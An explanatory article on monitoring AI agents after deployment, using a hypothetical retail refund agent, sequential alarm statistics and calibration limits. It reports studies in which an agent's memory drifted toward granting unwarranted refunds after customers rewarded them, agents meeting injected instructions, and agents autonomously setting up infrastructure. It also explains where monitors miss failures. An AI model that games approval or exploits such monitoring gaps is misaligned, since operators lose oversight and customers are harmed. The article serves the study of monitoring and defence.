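# Monitoring AI agents continuously after deployment, and why passing tests task by task is not enough

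## What a deployment is and what task tests leave out

An AI agent is a system built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that uses tools over many steps to do things such as look up records, send messages, change bookings and move money. Developers mostly test agents before release, one task at a time. Each task is a piece of work with a beginning and an end, after which the tester judges the result. Customers encounter the agent in a deployment, which includes all the work the agent does over the whole period it is in use, along with its tools, memory, users and updates. Monitoring after deployment means checking, while that work goes on, whether the agent still does what its operator wants.

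In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define "post-deployment" as the period after a system enters "at least partial working operation in production or application". They define "monitoring" as any type of measurement, potentially continuous, such as tracking, evaluation, data collection or information gathering. These definitions are broad enough that a pilot with fifty customers would count as post-deployment and a quarterly survey of users would count as monitoring.

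Rao and colleagues, who drew on workshops and a literature review, give three reasons to monitor. Operators need to confirm that a system works reliably and as expected in real conditions. They also need to track drift and unforeseen outputs. These can appear because a model may respond differently to the same input, or because the inputs change. Finally, operators need to notice unexpected consequences when a system enters a new or changing context. The report describes pre-release tests as valuable but limited, since developers run most of them in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the dynamics of real use.

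### A customer-service agent

A hypothetical retailer has a customer-service agent that handles 500 tasks a day for a year, or 182,500 tasks. The agent can look up orders, explain the returns policy and issue refunds. It stores notes on past conversations in a memory and retrieves them when a similar case comes up. A few times a year, the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version.

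A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for her money back. Handling her request is a task. The agent asks for the order number, checks her identity, reads the refund policy, refunds 40 dollars and sends a confirmation. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of these steps and the observations that followed each one. A label is a separate, trusted verdict on whether the refund was correct. An experienced employee could supply one by reading the conversation and checking the order against the policy.

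Employees cannot read 500 conversations a day, so the retailer might add a verifier, a model or program that scores how well a trajectory is going. For example, a second language model could score the conversation between 0 and 1 after every step. These scores are fast and inexpensive to produce, but they may be wrong, so they cannot replace labels. A monitor is the procedure that uses the scores, or any other trace of the agent's activity, to decide when to raise an alarm. *E-valuator* (2025) presents a method that keeps the verifier and the monitor separate. It takes the scores of any verifier and tests whether they look like those of successful or unsuccessful trajectories, while limiting the rate of false alarms.

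### What a task test contains

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a test similar to the kettle refund, in which a support agent handles a frustrated customer. The agent must verify the customer's identity, process a refund of no more than 100 and send a confirmation within ten turns. A program then checks that the ticket is marked "resolved" and the refund "processed", and a language model grades whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. The guide distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. For example, an agent may write in the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

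*τ-bench* (2024), a widely used set of customer-service tests, works on the same principle, with a language model playing the customer. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent succeeds if the final state of the database is identical to the one correct outcome and the agent's replies contain all the information the task calls for.

*AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives a general notation for task tests. A benchmark has $N$ tasks. On task $i$, the agent produces a trajectory of $T_i$ steps, and a verifier returns $s_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. (Here the verifier has an answer key, so its verdict can serve as a label.) The success rate is the sum of the $s_i$ divided by $N$. This notation is hard to apply to the retailer's year because nobody knows $N$ until the year is over, some conversations have no clear last step $T_i$,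 and the retailer never gets most of the $s_i$.

Repeating task tests after deployment can catch some failures but not others. Anthropic recommends adding tasks that an agent has learned to pass to a regression suite, a fixed set of tests that developers rerun to catch any decline. A retailer that reran 165 such tasks every night would probably notice if a model update broke refunds outright. But it would not notice a fault in the live agent's memory if every test began with an empty memory. It also would not notice that customers had started to ask for things the tests do not contain.

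### How the retailer's year differs from the kettle refund

A deployment has no final step at which someone can total the results. The customer with the kettle may come back three days later because the money has not arrived, and two weeks after that she may dispute the charge with her bank. It is unclear which of these events ended the task. Judging the whole year is harder still, because the retailer has to decide on day 40, from 20,000 conversations, whether to leave the agent running, and again on day 41. Each time the retailer checks the figures, it has another chance to mistake a random fluctuation for a fault.

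Verdicts are often missing or late. Suppose the retailer's staff review 20 of 500 conversations a day. The other 480 get no verdict, and customer feedback won't fill the gap evenly, because a customer who received a refund she wasn't entitled to has no reason to complain. Anthropic lists the lack of ground truth for grading among the weaknesses of production monitoring and describes user feedback as sparse and self-selected.

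Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, a preliminary working paper on a single firm, show how small the labelled share can be. They studied an agent that conducts roughly 32,000 to 91,000 live job interviews a week by voice and video. Between late March and late August 2026, the firm's reviewers scored 2,611 of them, which is fewer than four in a thousand even at the lowest weekly volume. For half of a batch, the score came about seven days after the interview. Scores also varied with the reviewer. Two reviewers of the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the main index, more than the agent's entire estimated improvement of 0.53 over the period, so the scores had to be corrected for who gave them before they could be trusted as labels.

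Tasks in a deployment can affect one another through memory and shared systems. In March, the retailer's agent might refund a customer who missed the return deadline, receive a five-star rating from her, and store the episode as a success. By April, it might be offering refunds to people who only asked where their parcel was. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a very similar case in a simulation. The researchers ran a service agent with a growing memory through 100 rounds of conversation and tested it with ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety fell sharply. In the logs, they found that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it, after which it associated refunds with high ratings. The experiment used one model and only ten queries per test, so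 it cannot establish how often this happens. But in a related experiment, where the researchers wrote the memories by hand, none of the models they tested behaved unsafely without memory.

User ratings seem to matter as well as the memory itself. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) put agents through three rounds of related questions in seven domains, including customer service, and stored each answer for the next round. When a simulated user rewarded risky shortcuts and punished caution, DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of unsafe answers rose from 85% in the first round to 89% in the third. Without that feedback, the rate fell from 84% to 81%. These shifts are small, and the rates were high from the start because the researchers had planted misleading entries in the memory. Still, the rise is consistent with the worry that an agent that learns from customers' approval could become less safe.

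Shared systems tie tasks together in the same way, even when the agent has no memory. If somebody enters a wrong price in the retailer's product database, every conversation that involves the product goes wrong the same afternoon. Those failures are not independent, and 500 tasks with a common cause provide much less information than 500 independent ones. Anthropic tells test designers to start each trial from a clean environment because leftovers from earlier trials cause correlated failures. That is sound advice for a test, but it means the test leaves out one way a deployment can go wrong.

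The agent's surroundings and software also change. In June the retailer extends its return window from 30 to 60 days, in September the vendor updates the model, and in December the agent hears from people who received a gift and have no order number. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that agents operate in environments that change unpredictably between and during sessions. Drift is the general term for a change over time in an agent's behaviour, inputs or surroundings.

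A log of one's own changes is not enough to identify the cause of drift. The largest single jump in the interviewing agent's adjusted scores came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the last logged release of production software. Zhang and Esposito could not tell whether an unlogged change had reached production, the vendor had changed the model without changing its name, or the interviews themselves had changed. A change in the interviews is quite possible, since the share of software and engineering roles had risen from 17% in March to 27% in May.

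Finally, even rare faults are likely to occur in deployment because the agent handles so many conversations. Suppose the agent refunds the wrong person's account in one conversation out of 10,000. A test of 165 tasks would very probably miss this fault, but the retailer should expect about 18 such refunds in the year.

### Alarms and their errors

A monitor can flag an acceptable case, which is a false alarm, or fail to flag a bad one, which is a missed detection. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases that it flags, and the missed detection rate is the share of bad cases that it does not flag.

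These shares can mislead when failures are uncommon. Suppose 490 of the retailer's 500 conversations in a day are fine and 10 are bad, and the monitor has a false alarm rate of 2% and a missed detection rate of 20%. It will flag about 10 good conversations and 8 bad ones. More than half of the alarms are false, so the monitor will seem usually wrong to an employee who has to look into each one, even though it is right about nearly every good conversation.

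Detection delay is the time, or the number of tasks, between the start of a problem and the alarm. If the agent's memory goes bad on Monday morning and the alarm sounds on Thursday morning, the delay is three days or 1,500 conversations. A more sensitive monitor would usually have sounded earlier, but it would also have sounded in more weeks when nothing was wrong. Those are the false alarms to worry about when an alarm covers the whole deployment rather than one conversation.

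### Questions for any monitor of a deployment

Before choosing a method, the retailer has to decide what counts as failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the usual kinds in customer service: wrong information, breaches of policy, incomplete transactions and misread intentions. An agent can improve on one measure and get worse on another. After a software release in April, Zhang and Esposito's interviewing agent scored better on the main index, but its rate of critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. Even with a written rule, it can be doubtful whether an agent failed. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, and that its solution was better for the customer than the expected one.

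The retailer must also specify the period over which it judges the agent. Each ten-dollar refund to a customer with a borderline complaint may be defensible, but over a quarter the refunds may add up to a loss that no manager would have approved, and labeling conversations one at a time would not reveal that loss.

The retailer also has to work out how many false alarms a month its staff will put up with before they stop reading them, and how quickly it must find a problem, given that each day of delay means another 500 conversations. It needs to find a leak of customers' addresses sooner than a curt tone.

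Monitoring a deployment requires choosing what to use as evidence, whether complaints, refund totals, a verifier's scores, or an audit. An audit is a careful review of a chosen sample of tasks to obtain labels. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement that accompanied the institute's definitions, lists among its open questions how to balance automated monitoring with monitoring that people validate, and how often to monitor.

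Somebody must also have the authority to stop the agent, or at least to suspend its power to issue refunds. Rao and colleagues quote a participant in NIST's workshops who complained that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". In Zhang and Esposito's economic model, an evaluation programme has a gross value of zero if its findings cannot change what the firm repairs, no matter how large the samples are or how often the firm collects them.

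## Judging one task while it runs

A monitor that reads the kettle conversation after the refund has gone out can only report a mistake. To prevent one, it has to judge the conversation after every step, without knowing how many steps remain. Each check of a sound task is another chance to raise a false alarm. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that, if errors at different checks are independent, a 5% false alarm rate per check becomes a 23% chance of at least one false alarm over five checks, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty.

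*Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that classical tests fix the number of observations in advance, so the stated error rate no longer holds if a tester checks repeatedly and stops at the first significant result. An anytime-valid guarantee holds however often the tester checks and whenever they stop. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues developed such a guarantee for single tasks in *E-valuator*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in May 2026.

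### Success as the null hypothesis

The method uses the verifier's score $S_t$ after each step $t$ and needs no access to the inner workings of the verifier or the agent. It assumes that the scores follow one probability distribution, $P_1$, in tasks that end in success and another, $P_0$, in tasks that end in failure.

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which the tester keeps until the evidence against it is strong enough. Here the null hypothesis is that the current task will succeed, and raising an alarm means rejecting it. The operator chooses a limit $\alpha$, and the monitor has to satisfy

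$$\Pr(\text{alarm at any step} \mid \text{the task succeeds}) \le \alpha.$$

The limit applies to the whole task, however many steps it takes. It does not cover failing tasks, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it. Researchers therefore also report a monitor's power, the share of failing tasks it flags, which equals one minus the missed detection rate.

### The density ratio

*E-valuator* turns the scores so far into a single number, the density ratio:

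$$M_t = \frac{p_0(S_1,\dots,S_t)}{p_1(S_1,\dots,S_t)}, \qquad M_0 = 1.$$

The numerator is the probability density of this sequence of scores among failing tasks, and the denominator is its density among successful ones. If $M_t$ is 10, the scores are ten times as likely on a failing task as on a successful one.

Suppose the retailer's verifier gives only low or high scores. A low score has probability 0.6 on a failing task and 0.2 on a successful one, and the scores are independent given the outcome. Each low score multiplies $M$ by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each high score multiplies it by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If the agent handling the kettle refund gets the scores low, high, low, low, low, $M$ starts at 1 and becomes 3, 1.5, 4.5, 13.5 and finally 40.5.

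On a successful task, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the expected value of $M$ after the next step equals its current value. A process with this property is called a martingale, and one that starts at 1 and never becomes negative is a test martingale. On a failing task, the average multiplier is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 2, so the expected value of $M$ doubles with every step.

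The martingale property does not depend on the numbers in this example, or on independent scores. On a successful task the next score $s$ has density $p_1(s \mid \text{past})$, so the expected value of $M_t$ is

$$M_{t-1}\int \frac{p_0(s \mid \text{past})}{p_1(s \mid \text{past})}\,p_1(s \mid \text{past})\,ds = M_{t-1}\int p_0(s \mid \text{past})\,ds = M_{t-1}.$$

The two $p_1$ terms cancel, and the density that remains integrates to 1. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes the same construction in terms of e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose expected value, given the past, is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. The running product of e-values is an e-process, which accumulates evidence against the null hypothesis. The multipliers 3 and 0.5 in the retailer's example are e-values.

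### Ville's inequality and the threshold

The monitor can raise an alarm when $M$ reaches $1/\alpha$, because on a successful task the probability that $M$ ever gets that high is at most $\alpha$. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with an expected value of 1 has at most a 1-in-20 chance of being 20 or more at any single check. Ville's inequality, as *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) explains, extends the bound to the whole path of $M$.

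Suppose we start with one dollar for each of 1,000 successful tasks and place a fair bet on each task at every step. The expected total stays at 1,000 dollars, whatever rule we use to stop betting. If we stop betting on a task once its balance reaches 20 dollars, then on average at most 50 tasks can reach that balance, because 50 balances of 20 dollars add up to the entire 1,000. An alarm threshold of 20 therefore keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%.

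Three low scores in a row bring $M$ to 27 and trigger the alarm. Two bring it only to 9, so the monitor can never flag a task with two steps. With a limit of 0.1%, the threshold is 1,000, and triggering the alarm takes at least seven low scores. For a task of ten steps, adding up the probabilities of all the sequences that reach 20 shows that the monitor flags 72% of failing tasks and 2.6% of successful ones. A monitor that raised an alarm at any low score would flag 89% of the successful tasks.

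The density ratio also tends to reach the threshold early on failing tasks, because no other e-process has a higher expected logarithm at the moment of stopping.

Because failures are uncommon, an alarm can still be more likely false than true. With 10 bad conversations among the retailer's 500, an $M$ of exactly 20 raises the odds of failure from 10:490 to 200:490, a 29% chance.

### Learning the ratio and the threshold

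The retailer does not know $p_0$ and $p_1$, so it has to estimate their ratio from a calibration set, which consists of past tasks with labels. In their experiments, Sadhuka and colleagues split this set in half. They used the first half to train a simple classifier for each step, which estimates the probability of success $\hat g_t$ from the scores so far. With $\hat\pi$ for the share of calibration tasks that succeeded, Bayes' rule gives the estimated ratio

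$$\hat M_t = \frac{1-\hat g_t}{\hat g_t}\cdot\frac{\hat\pi}{1-\hat\pi}.$$

If 90% of calibration tasks succeeded and the classifier puts the current task's chance of success at 60%, then $\hat M_t$ is (0.4/0.6) × (0.9/0.1) = 6.

An estimated ratio is no longer an exact martingale, so the threshold $1/\alpha$ loses its guarantee. The method therefore learns a threshold from the second half of the calibration set. For every successful task in that half, it records the highest value $\hat M$ reached. It then picks one of these maxima as the threshold, high enough that $\hat M$ should exceed it in few future successful tasks.

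With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration tasks, the false alarm rate is at most $\alpha$. The chance that an unlucky calibration set makes the threshold too low is at most $\delta$. Averaged over all possible calibration sets, the false alarm rate is therefore at most $\alpha + \delta$.

The calibration set needs at least $\log\delta/\log(1-\alpha)$ successful tasks, which is 59 when $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 5%. The highest finite threshold available is the largest maximum in the set. That threshold is too low if every maximum in the set falls below the level that only 5% of successful tasks exceed. With 59 tasks, the probability of this is $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%. With 200 successful tasks, the method can use a lower threshold, the fifth-highest maximum. With fewer than 59, it sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alarm.

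Stricter limits require many more labels. If $\alpha$ is 0.1% and $\delta$ stays at 5%, the minimum is 2,995 successful tasks. The retailer's staff review 20 conversations a day, of which about 19.6 are successes, so collecting that many would take five months, or ten if half of the labels went into estimating the ratio.

A monitor with an infinite threshold never raises an alarm, so it has no false alarms and an operator could easily mistake it for a good one. Gao encountered this with a monitor that reads a model's internal activations while an agent works in customer-management software. Gao had only 23 independent calibration cases, but a 10% limit on false alarms required 29 and a 5% limit required 59. The monitor so calibrated raised no alarms during the test, and Gao did not count its zero false alarm rate as a success.

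### Results on six datasets

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on three sets of math problems (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and three question-answering datasets (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). Two of the agents, Aviary and OctoTools, call tools, and Claude Haiku 3.5 scored their progress after each call. The third was Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. A process reward model, which is trained to judge single steps of reasoning, scored its progress. The researchers used 20% of each dataset for calibration and the rest for testing, and repeated this over 50 random splits.

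The method kept the false alarm rate below the limit on all six datasets at every limit they tried. Among the methods that did so, none had higher power. They report these results for HotpotQA at a limit of 40%:

| Method | Successful tasks flagged | Failing tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio with a learned threshold | 31% | 78% |
| Density ratio with a threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
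| Raw verifier score with a learned threshold | 12% | 36% |
| Raw verifier score with the limit itself as threshold | 60% | 84% |

The Ville variant also exceeded its limits on MATH, MMLU-Pro and AIME, probably because of errors in the estimated ratio. The learned threshold therefore seems necessary in practice, although in theory it would not be needed if the ratio were exact.

Making the verifier's scores accurate as probabilities does not solve the problem either. Suppose 99% of tasks score 0.005, 1% score 0.5, and both scores match the true chance of success. An operator who wants a 1% false alarm rate might flag every task that scores below 0.01. That would flag about half of all successful tasks, because the low-scoring group is large enough to produce about half of the successes.

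The method also flagged failing runs sooner. On MATH, at a limit of 30%, it took 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives. Stopping flagged runs early saves tokens, the units of text that a model produces and its operator pays for. Without the monitor, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 57% of the problems using 381,804 tokens. When the monitor stopped flagged runs, it solved 49% using 84% as many tokens. This was a better tradeoff than using the raw scores, but it still lost about one correct answer in seven.

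These tests are limited evidence for a retailer. The problems had answer keys, none involved customers, and the results quoted above are for limits of 30% and 40%, which few customer-service departments would accept. The verifiers were also weak. Their AUROC, the probability that a verifier ranks a random successful case above a random failing one, ranged from 0.59 on MMLU-Pro to 0.70 on MedQA, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

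### A single threshold on the raw score

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, question whether the density ratio is worth the trouble. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score drops below a fixed threshold $\lambda$, which is the same at every step. One way they set $\lambda$ is conformal risk control, a method that uses labelled cases to limit an average error. It takes the highest $\lambda$ for which

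$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon,$$

where $n$ is the number of successful calibration tasks, $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the share of them that the threshold would flag, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit. The term $1/(n+1)$ treats the next task as a certain false alarm, as a precaution.

Even if $\lambda$ flags no calibration task, $1/(n+1)$ must not exceed the limit, which requires at least 19 successes for a limit of 5% and 99 for 1%. *ConfGuard* (2026), which applies conformal risk control to agents that plan machine maintenance, reports that with only 50 calibration engines and a limit of 1%, the threshold was infinite and the monitor never acted.

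Conformal risk control needs fewer labels than *E-valuator* because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the false alarm rate only on average over possible calibration sets, and an operator has just one. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds in an equivalent way on 718 successful customer service runs from τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench that includes retail and phone support. With a nominal limit of 10%, the monitor flagged between 10.8% and 13.1% of successful test runs, depending on how far ahead it was set to predict failure. Most of this excess could be chance, since sampling variation of one or two percentage points is normal with so few runs, but an operator who had promised 10% would still have exceeded it in every version.

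Schirmer and colleagues also set $\lambda$ with a stricter bound that holds with high probability, like the guarantee of the learned threshold above. They compared both versions with *E-valuator* on MATH, using solutions from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. All the monitors used the same scores from a process reward model. The stricter version of the simple threshold had about the same power as the density ratio with a learned threshold, and conformal risk control had somewhat more power than the stricter version.

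The one guarantee that failed in this comparison was for the density ratio with the $1/\alpha$ threshold, which exceeded its false alarm limit on Mistral's solutions at 5% and 10%. These are the two strictest levels, where a failure would matter most to an operator. The version with a learned threshold stayed within its limits, which agrees with the earlier results on the Ville variant.

The simple monitors raised their alarms about halfway through a wrong solution, well before the density-ratio monitors did. This appears to contradict the earlier finding that the density ratio is faster, but the measurements differ. Schirmer and colleagues averaged each monitor's delay only over the failures it caught. The density-ratio monitors caught more failures, and if the extra ones were hard cases that became apparent late, they would raise those monitors' average delay. The delay figures therefore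 favour the simple monitors by an unknown amount.

The papers also report different results for power. In the earlier study, a learned threshold on the raw score caught less than half as many failures on HotpotQA as one on the density ratio. The gap nearly vanished in the later study, possibly because its verifier was better. If a single low score is already strong evidence of failure, a monitor gains little by accumulating weaker evidence over several steps. Neither paper tests this explanation directly.

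An operator who worries more about missed failures than false alarms can calibrate the threshold on failed tasks instead of successful ones. Schirmer and colleagues did this by choosing the lowest threshold that kept the missed detection rate within a limit. They argue that *E-valuator* cannot enforce such a limit, although its description suggests swapping the two hypotheses. The swapped test would clear tasks that look successful, and the operator would have to treat every uncleared task as suspect. Both approaches need labelled failures, which a retailer with ten failures a day collects slowly. Strict limits on missed detections also cause many false alarms.

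### A monitor is only as good as its signal

Guarantees on false alarms hold even if the verifier's scores are useless, but then the monitor catches hardly any failures. When Schirmer and colleagues monitored for harmful text, their monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs on the FineHarm dataset, where the verifier was trained specifically for this task. Power stayed below 80% on conversations in which testers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, where the scores came from Llama Guard, a general safety classifier.

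They also tried a signal that was already available, the probability the model had assigned to each word fragment it wrote. On Mistral's mathematics solutions, at a limit of about 30%, power was around 50% with this signal, compared with over 90% with the process reward model.

A monitor with a good AUROC can still be useless as an alarm, because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds and a strict limit on false alarms allows only the most extreme ones. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports a monitor with an AUROC of 0.745 on 1,882 agent runs. With false alarms limited to 5%, it caught 4.8% of the failures, about as many as flagging 5% of runs at random would catch. One of the activation monitors that Gao tested had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting.

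A verifier's accuracy also depends on what it is given to read. For *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs. Four types of fault left the final reply to the customer unchanged. A language model given only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, but it flagged the original correct runs just as often because the request and reply were the same. When Mohammadi had the same model check each step, it flagged every fault of these four types and none of 100 correct runs. In the retailer's case, a verifier that reads only the agent's confirmation could not detect a refund to the wrong account.

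### What the guarantee takes for granted

All these methods assume that a task ends. *E-valuator* tests the null hypothesis that the final output is correct, and it learns its threshold from the highest value of $\hat M$ over each complete run. If a customer can still dispute a refund weeks later, it is unclear when the run is complete. Very long tasks are a problem even if they end. Beyond the longest length at which the calibration data contain both successes and failures, the method keeps using its last estimator, which was not trained on such tasks.

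Calibration also assumes that its tasks are labeled correctly. Labels supplied by benchmarks can be wrong about what an operator cares about. Huang and colleagues checked 265 retail runs that τ²-Bench counts as successes against five rules from the shop's policies, such as cancelling an order only while it is pending, and found violations in 21. If such runs enter the calibration set as successes, their suspicious scores can raise the threshold and make the monitor less sensitive. Substitutes for missing labels also introduce errors.

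Finally, new tasks have to resemble the calibration tasks. Gao set thresholds to limit false alarms to 10% on AgentDojo, a test in which agents encounter malicious instructions in the data they read. On new cases, the main monitors raised false alarms at rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. Gao calculates that if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, a rate as high as 18.7% would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) calibrated on three of AgentDojo's four sets of tools and tested on the fourth. Conformal risk control kept to its 2% limit in only 12 of 24 combinations of model and tool set. The retailer's monitor could also exceed its limit when the agent gets a new tool or customers start asking about gifts.

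The limit is also an average over all successful tasks, so some customers may get far more false alarms than average. In one of Gao's comparisons, a monitor flagged 2.7% of safe cases overall but 14% of those involving the messaging program Slack. There were only two false alarms, both in Slack, so the example illustrates the possibility but is too small to measure it well.

Even when every premise holds, the guarantee applies to each task separately. If the retailer's agent completes 500 tasks successfully in a day, a 5% limit allows 25 expected false alarms, or 9,125 over a year at that rate. The monitor also resets $M$ to 1 at the start of every task, so it carries no evidence from one customer to the next. It has no rule for deciding whether 35 alarms in one day are due to chance or the start of a fault. Deciding that requires change detection over many tasks.

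The retailer could ask for a stricter limit, such as one expected false alarm a week. With 3,500 successful tasks a week, that is an $\alpha$ of about 0.03%. With $\delta$ at 5%, the learned threshold would then require 10,484 successful calibration tasks. Collecting them at 20 reviews a day would take almost a year and a half, and the vendor would have replaced the model several times by then.

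## From the failure rate of a task to the risk of a deployment

The retailer should expect about 18 wrong-account refunds a year, which is the failure rate $p$ (1 in 10,000) multiplied by the number of tasks $N$. For more serious failures, such as a leak of the whole customer database, the retailer will care more about whether one happens at all.

Suppose that every task fails with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. One task succeeds with probability $1-p$ and all $N$ succeed with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one failure is

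$$1-(1-p)^N,$$

which is close to $1-e^{-Np}$ when $p$ is small. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is 5% for a day of 500 conversations, 30% for a week and 78% for a 30-day month. Over a year, a failure is all but certain.

The formula also applies to the steps within a task. If each step goes wrong 1% of the time and the agent never corrects its mistakes, a ten-step task fails 9.6% of the time and a 100-step task fails 63% of the time, even if the error rate per step does not rise during a long run.

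### What a clean test record supports

Suppose the retailer runs 300 tests and the agent passes them all. An agent with a failure rate of 1% would pass all 300 about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$, and an agent with a higher failure rate would do so less often. The retailer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. After $n$ tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

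A 1% failure rate would still mean 100 failures in 10,000 tasks. The true number may be far lower, but the 300 tests are too few to show that.

To keep the chance of any failure in 10,000 tasks below 1%, the agent needs a failure rate of about one in a million or less. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence takes about 3 million clean tests. More generally, the number of tests per deployment task is

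$$\frac{n}{N} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.$$

For the retailer's 182,500 tasks a year, this comes to 54 million tests. Showing only that a year without failure is more likely than not would still take about 790,000 tests.

Experience in deployment does not solve the problem quickly either. Suppose the agent completes its first year without a failure, and somebody has checked every conversation. The highest failure rate consistent with this record at 95% confidence would mean a 95% chance of at least one failure in the second year, which is a worst case. Someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would put the chance at about 50%, which is still too high for a leak of the customer database.

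### Failures with a common cause

Dependence between tasks leaves the expected number of failures unchanged but can completely change the chance of having any. Take a failure rate of 0.1% and 1,000 tasks:

| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 tasks fail | practically zero | 0.1% |
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |

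If failures are independent, the retailer will almost never see more than five in 1,000 tasks, and one employee can correct them. If failures share a cause, such as a wrong entry in the product database, the retailer will usually see none but will occasionally have 1,000 angry customers on the same day. In that case, a formula that assumes independence would overstate how often incidents happen and badly understate how large they can be.

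Test results can share a cause too. If the retailer runs all 300 tests on the same afternoon against the same database, it learns a good deal about faults that affect conversations separately, but it sees only one state of the database. To bound the share of bad days at 1%, it would need to test on about 300 separate days.

Most real cases are probably somewhere in between. If the outcomes of any two tasks on the same day have correlation $\rho$, then $N$ tasks determine the failure rate about as precisely as

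$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, the retailer's 500 daily conversations are worth about 83.

### Harm that takes several steps

So far, one mistake has been enough to cause a failure, but some harms require several. A fraudster who wants a large payout might have to pass the identity check, persuade the agent to accept a false claim, get it to raise the refund limit and then get it to add a new bank account. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, a preprint by Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), works out what a clean test record implies for harms of this kind. It is about agents that might carry out a dangerous task themselves, such as setting up their own infrastructure, but the same mathematics applies to the fraud example.

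The method divides the harmful task into $k$ milestones in a fixed order. For each milestone, a tester prepares the situation at its start and tries the milestone several times from that point. If every try fails, the record is a clean sheet. A campaign in deployment may consist of $B$ attempts, each of which is one try at one milestone. A fraudster who passes two milestones and fails at the third has used three attempts.

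The risk of such a campaign depends on what a failed attempt erases. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. Under full reset, any failure sends the fraudster back to the beginning, so he needs $k$ successes in a row. Such a run can start at roughly $B$ places, and each time it has probability $p^k$ of succeeding throughout. The chance of completing the task is therefore approximately

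$$Bp^k.$$

Under full retention, a failure costs only the attempt, so the $k$ successes can fall anywhere among the $B$ attempts. There are about $B^k/k!$ ways to place them, and the chance of completion is approximately

$$\frac{(Bp)^k}{k!}.$$

Both approximations hold only when there are many attempts and the risk is small. With four milestones, a success rate of 0.1% and 100 attempts, the chance is 1 in 10 billion under full reset and about 4 in a million under full retention. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the chance under full reset and multiplies it by 16 under full retention.

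An agent's memory can move a deployment from one rule towards the other. A fraudster who fails has to begin again if every conversation starts afresh, but if the agent stores a note that it has verified his identity, he can skip that step in the next conversation. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call such a point a checkpoint, because a later failure erases only the progress made since.

Their main example uses results from 2024, when Phuong and colleagues tested two versions of Google's Gemini 1.0 on a task with four milestones. Both models failed all ten unguided tries at each milestone. Forty failures do not prove that the success rates are zero. If the four rates are equal, they could be as high as 8.8% before the chance of forty failures fell below 1 in 40. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues then calculate how many attempts the agent can make before its chance of completing the task might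 exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. Under full reset, the simple bound $(B-3)p^4$ certifies 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted calculation extends this to 185. Under full retention, the same forty results certify only 10.

The amount of testing needed for large campaigns differs even more. To show at confidence $1-\alpha$ that the chance of completion is at most $\epsilon$, a tester needs approximately

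$$\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\frac{B}{\epsilon}\right)^{1/k} \text{ clean results under full reset, and } \quad \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{B}{(k!\,\epsilon)^{1/k}} \text{ under full retention.}$$

For four milestones, a million attempts and a target of 1 in 10,000, this comes to about 1,200 clean results under full reset and 16 million under full retention. With a single milestone, the two formulas are the same. For 10,000 tasks, a 1% target and 95% confidence, they give the 3 million tests calculated above. Having several milestones greatly reduces the number of tests needed for certification, but only if a failure erases progress.

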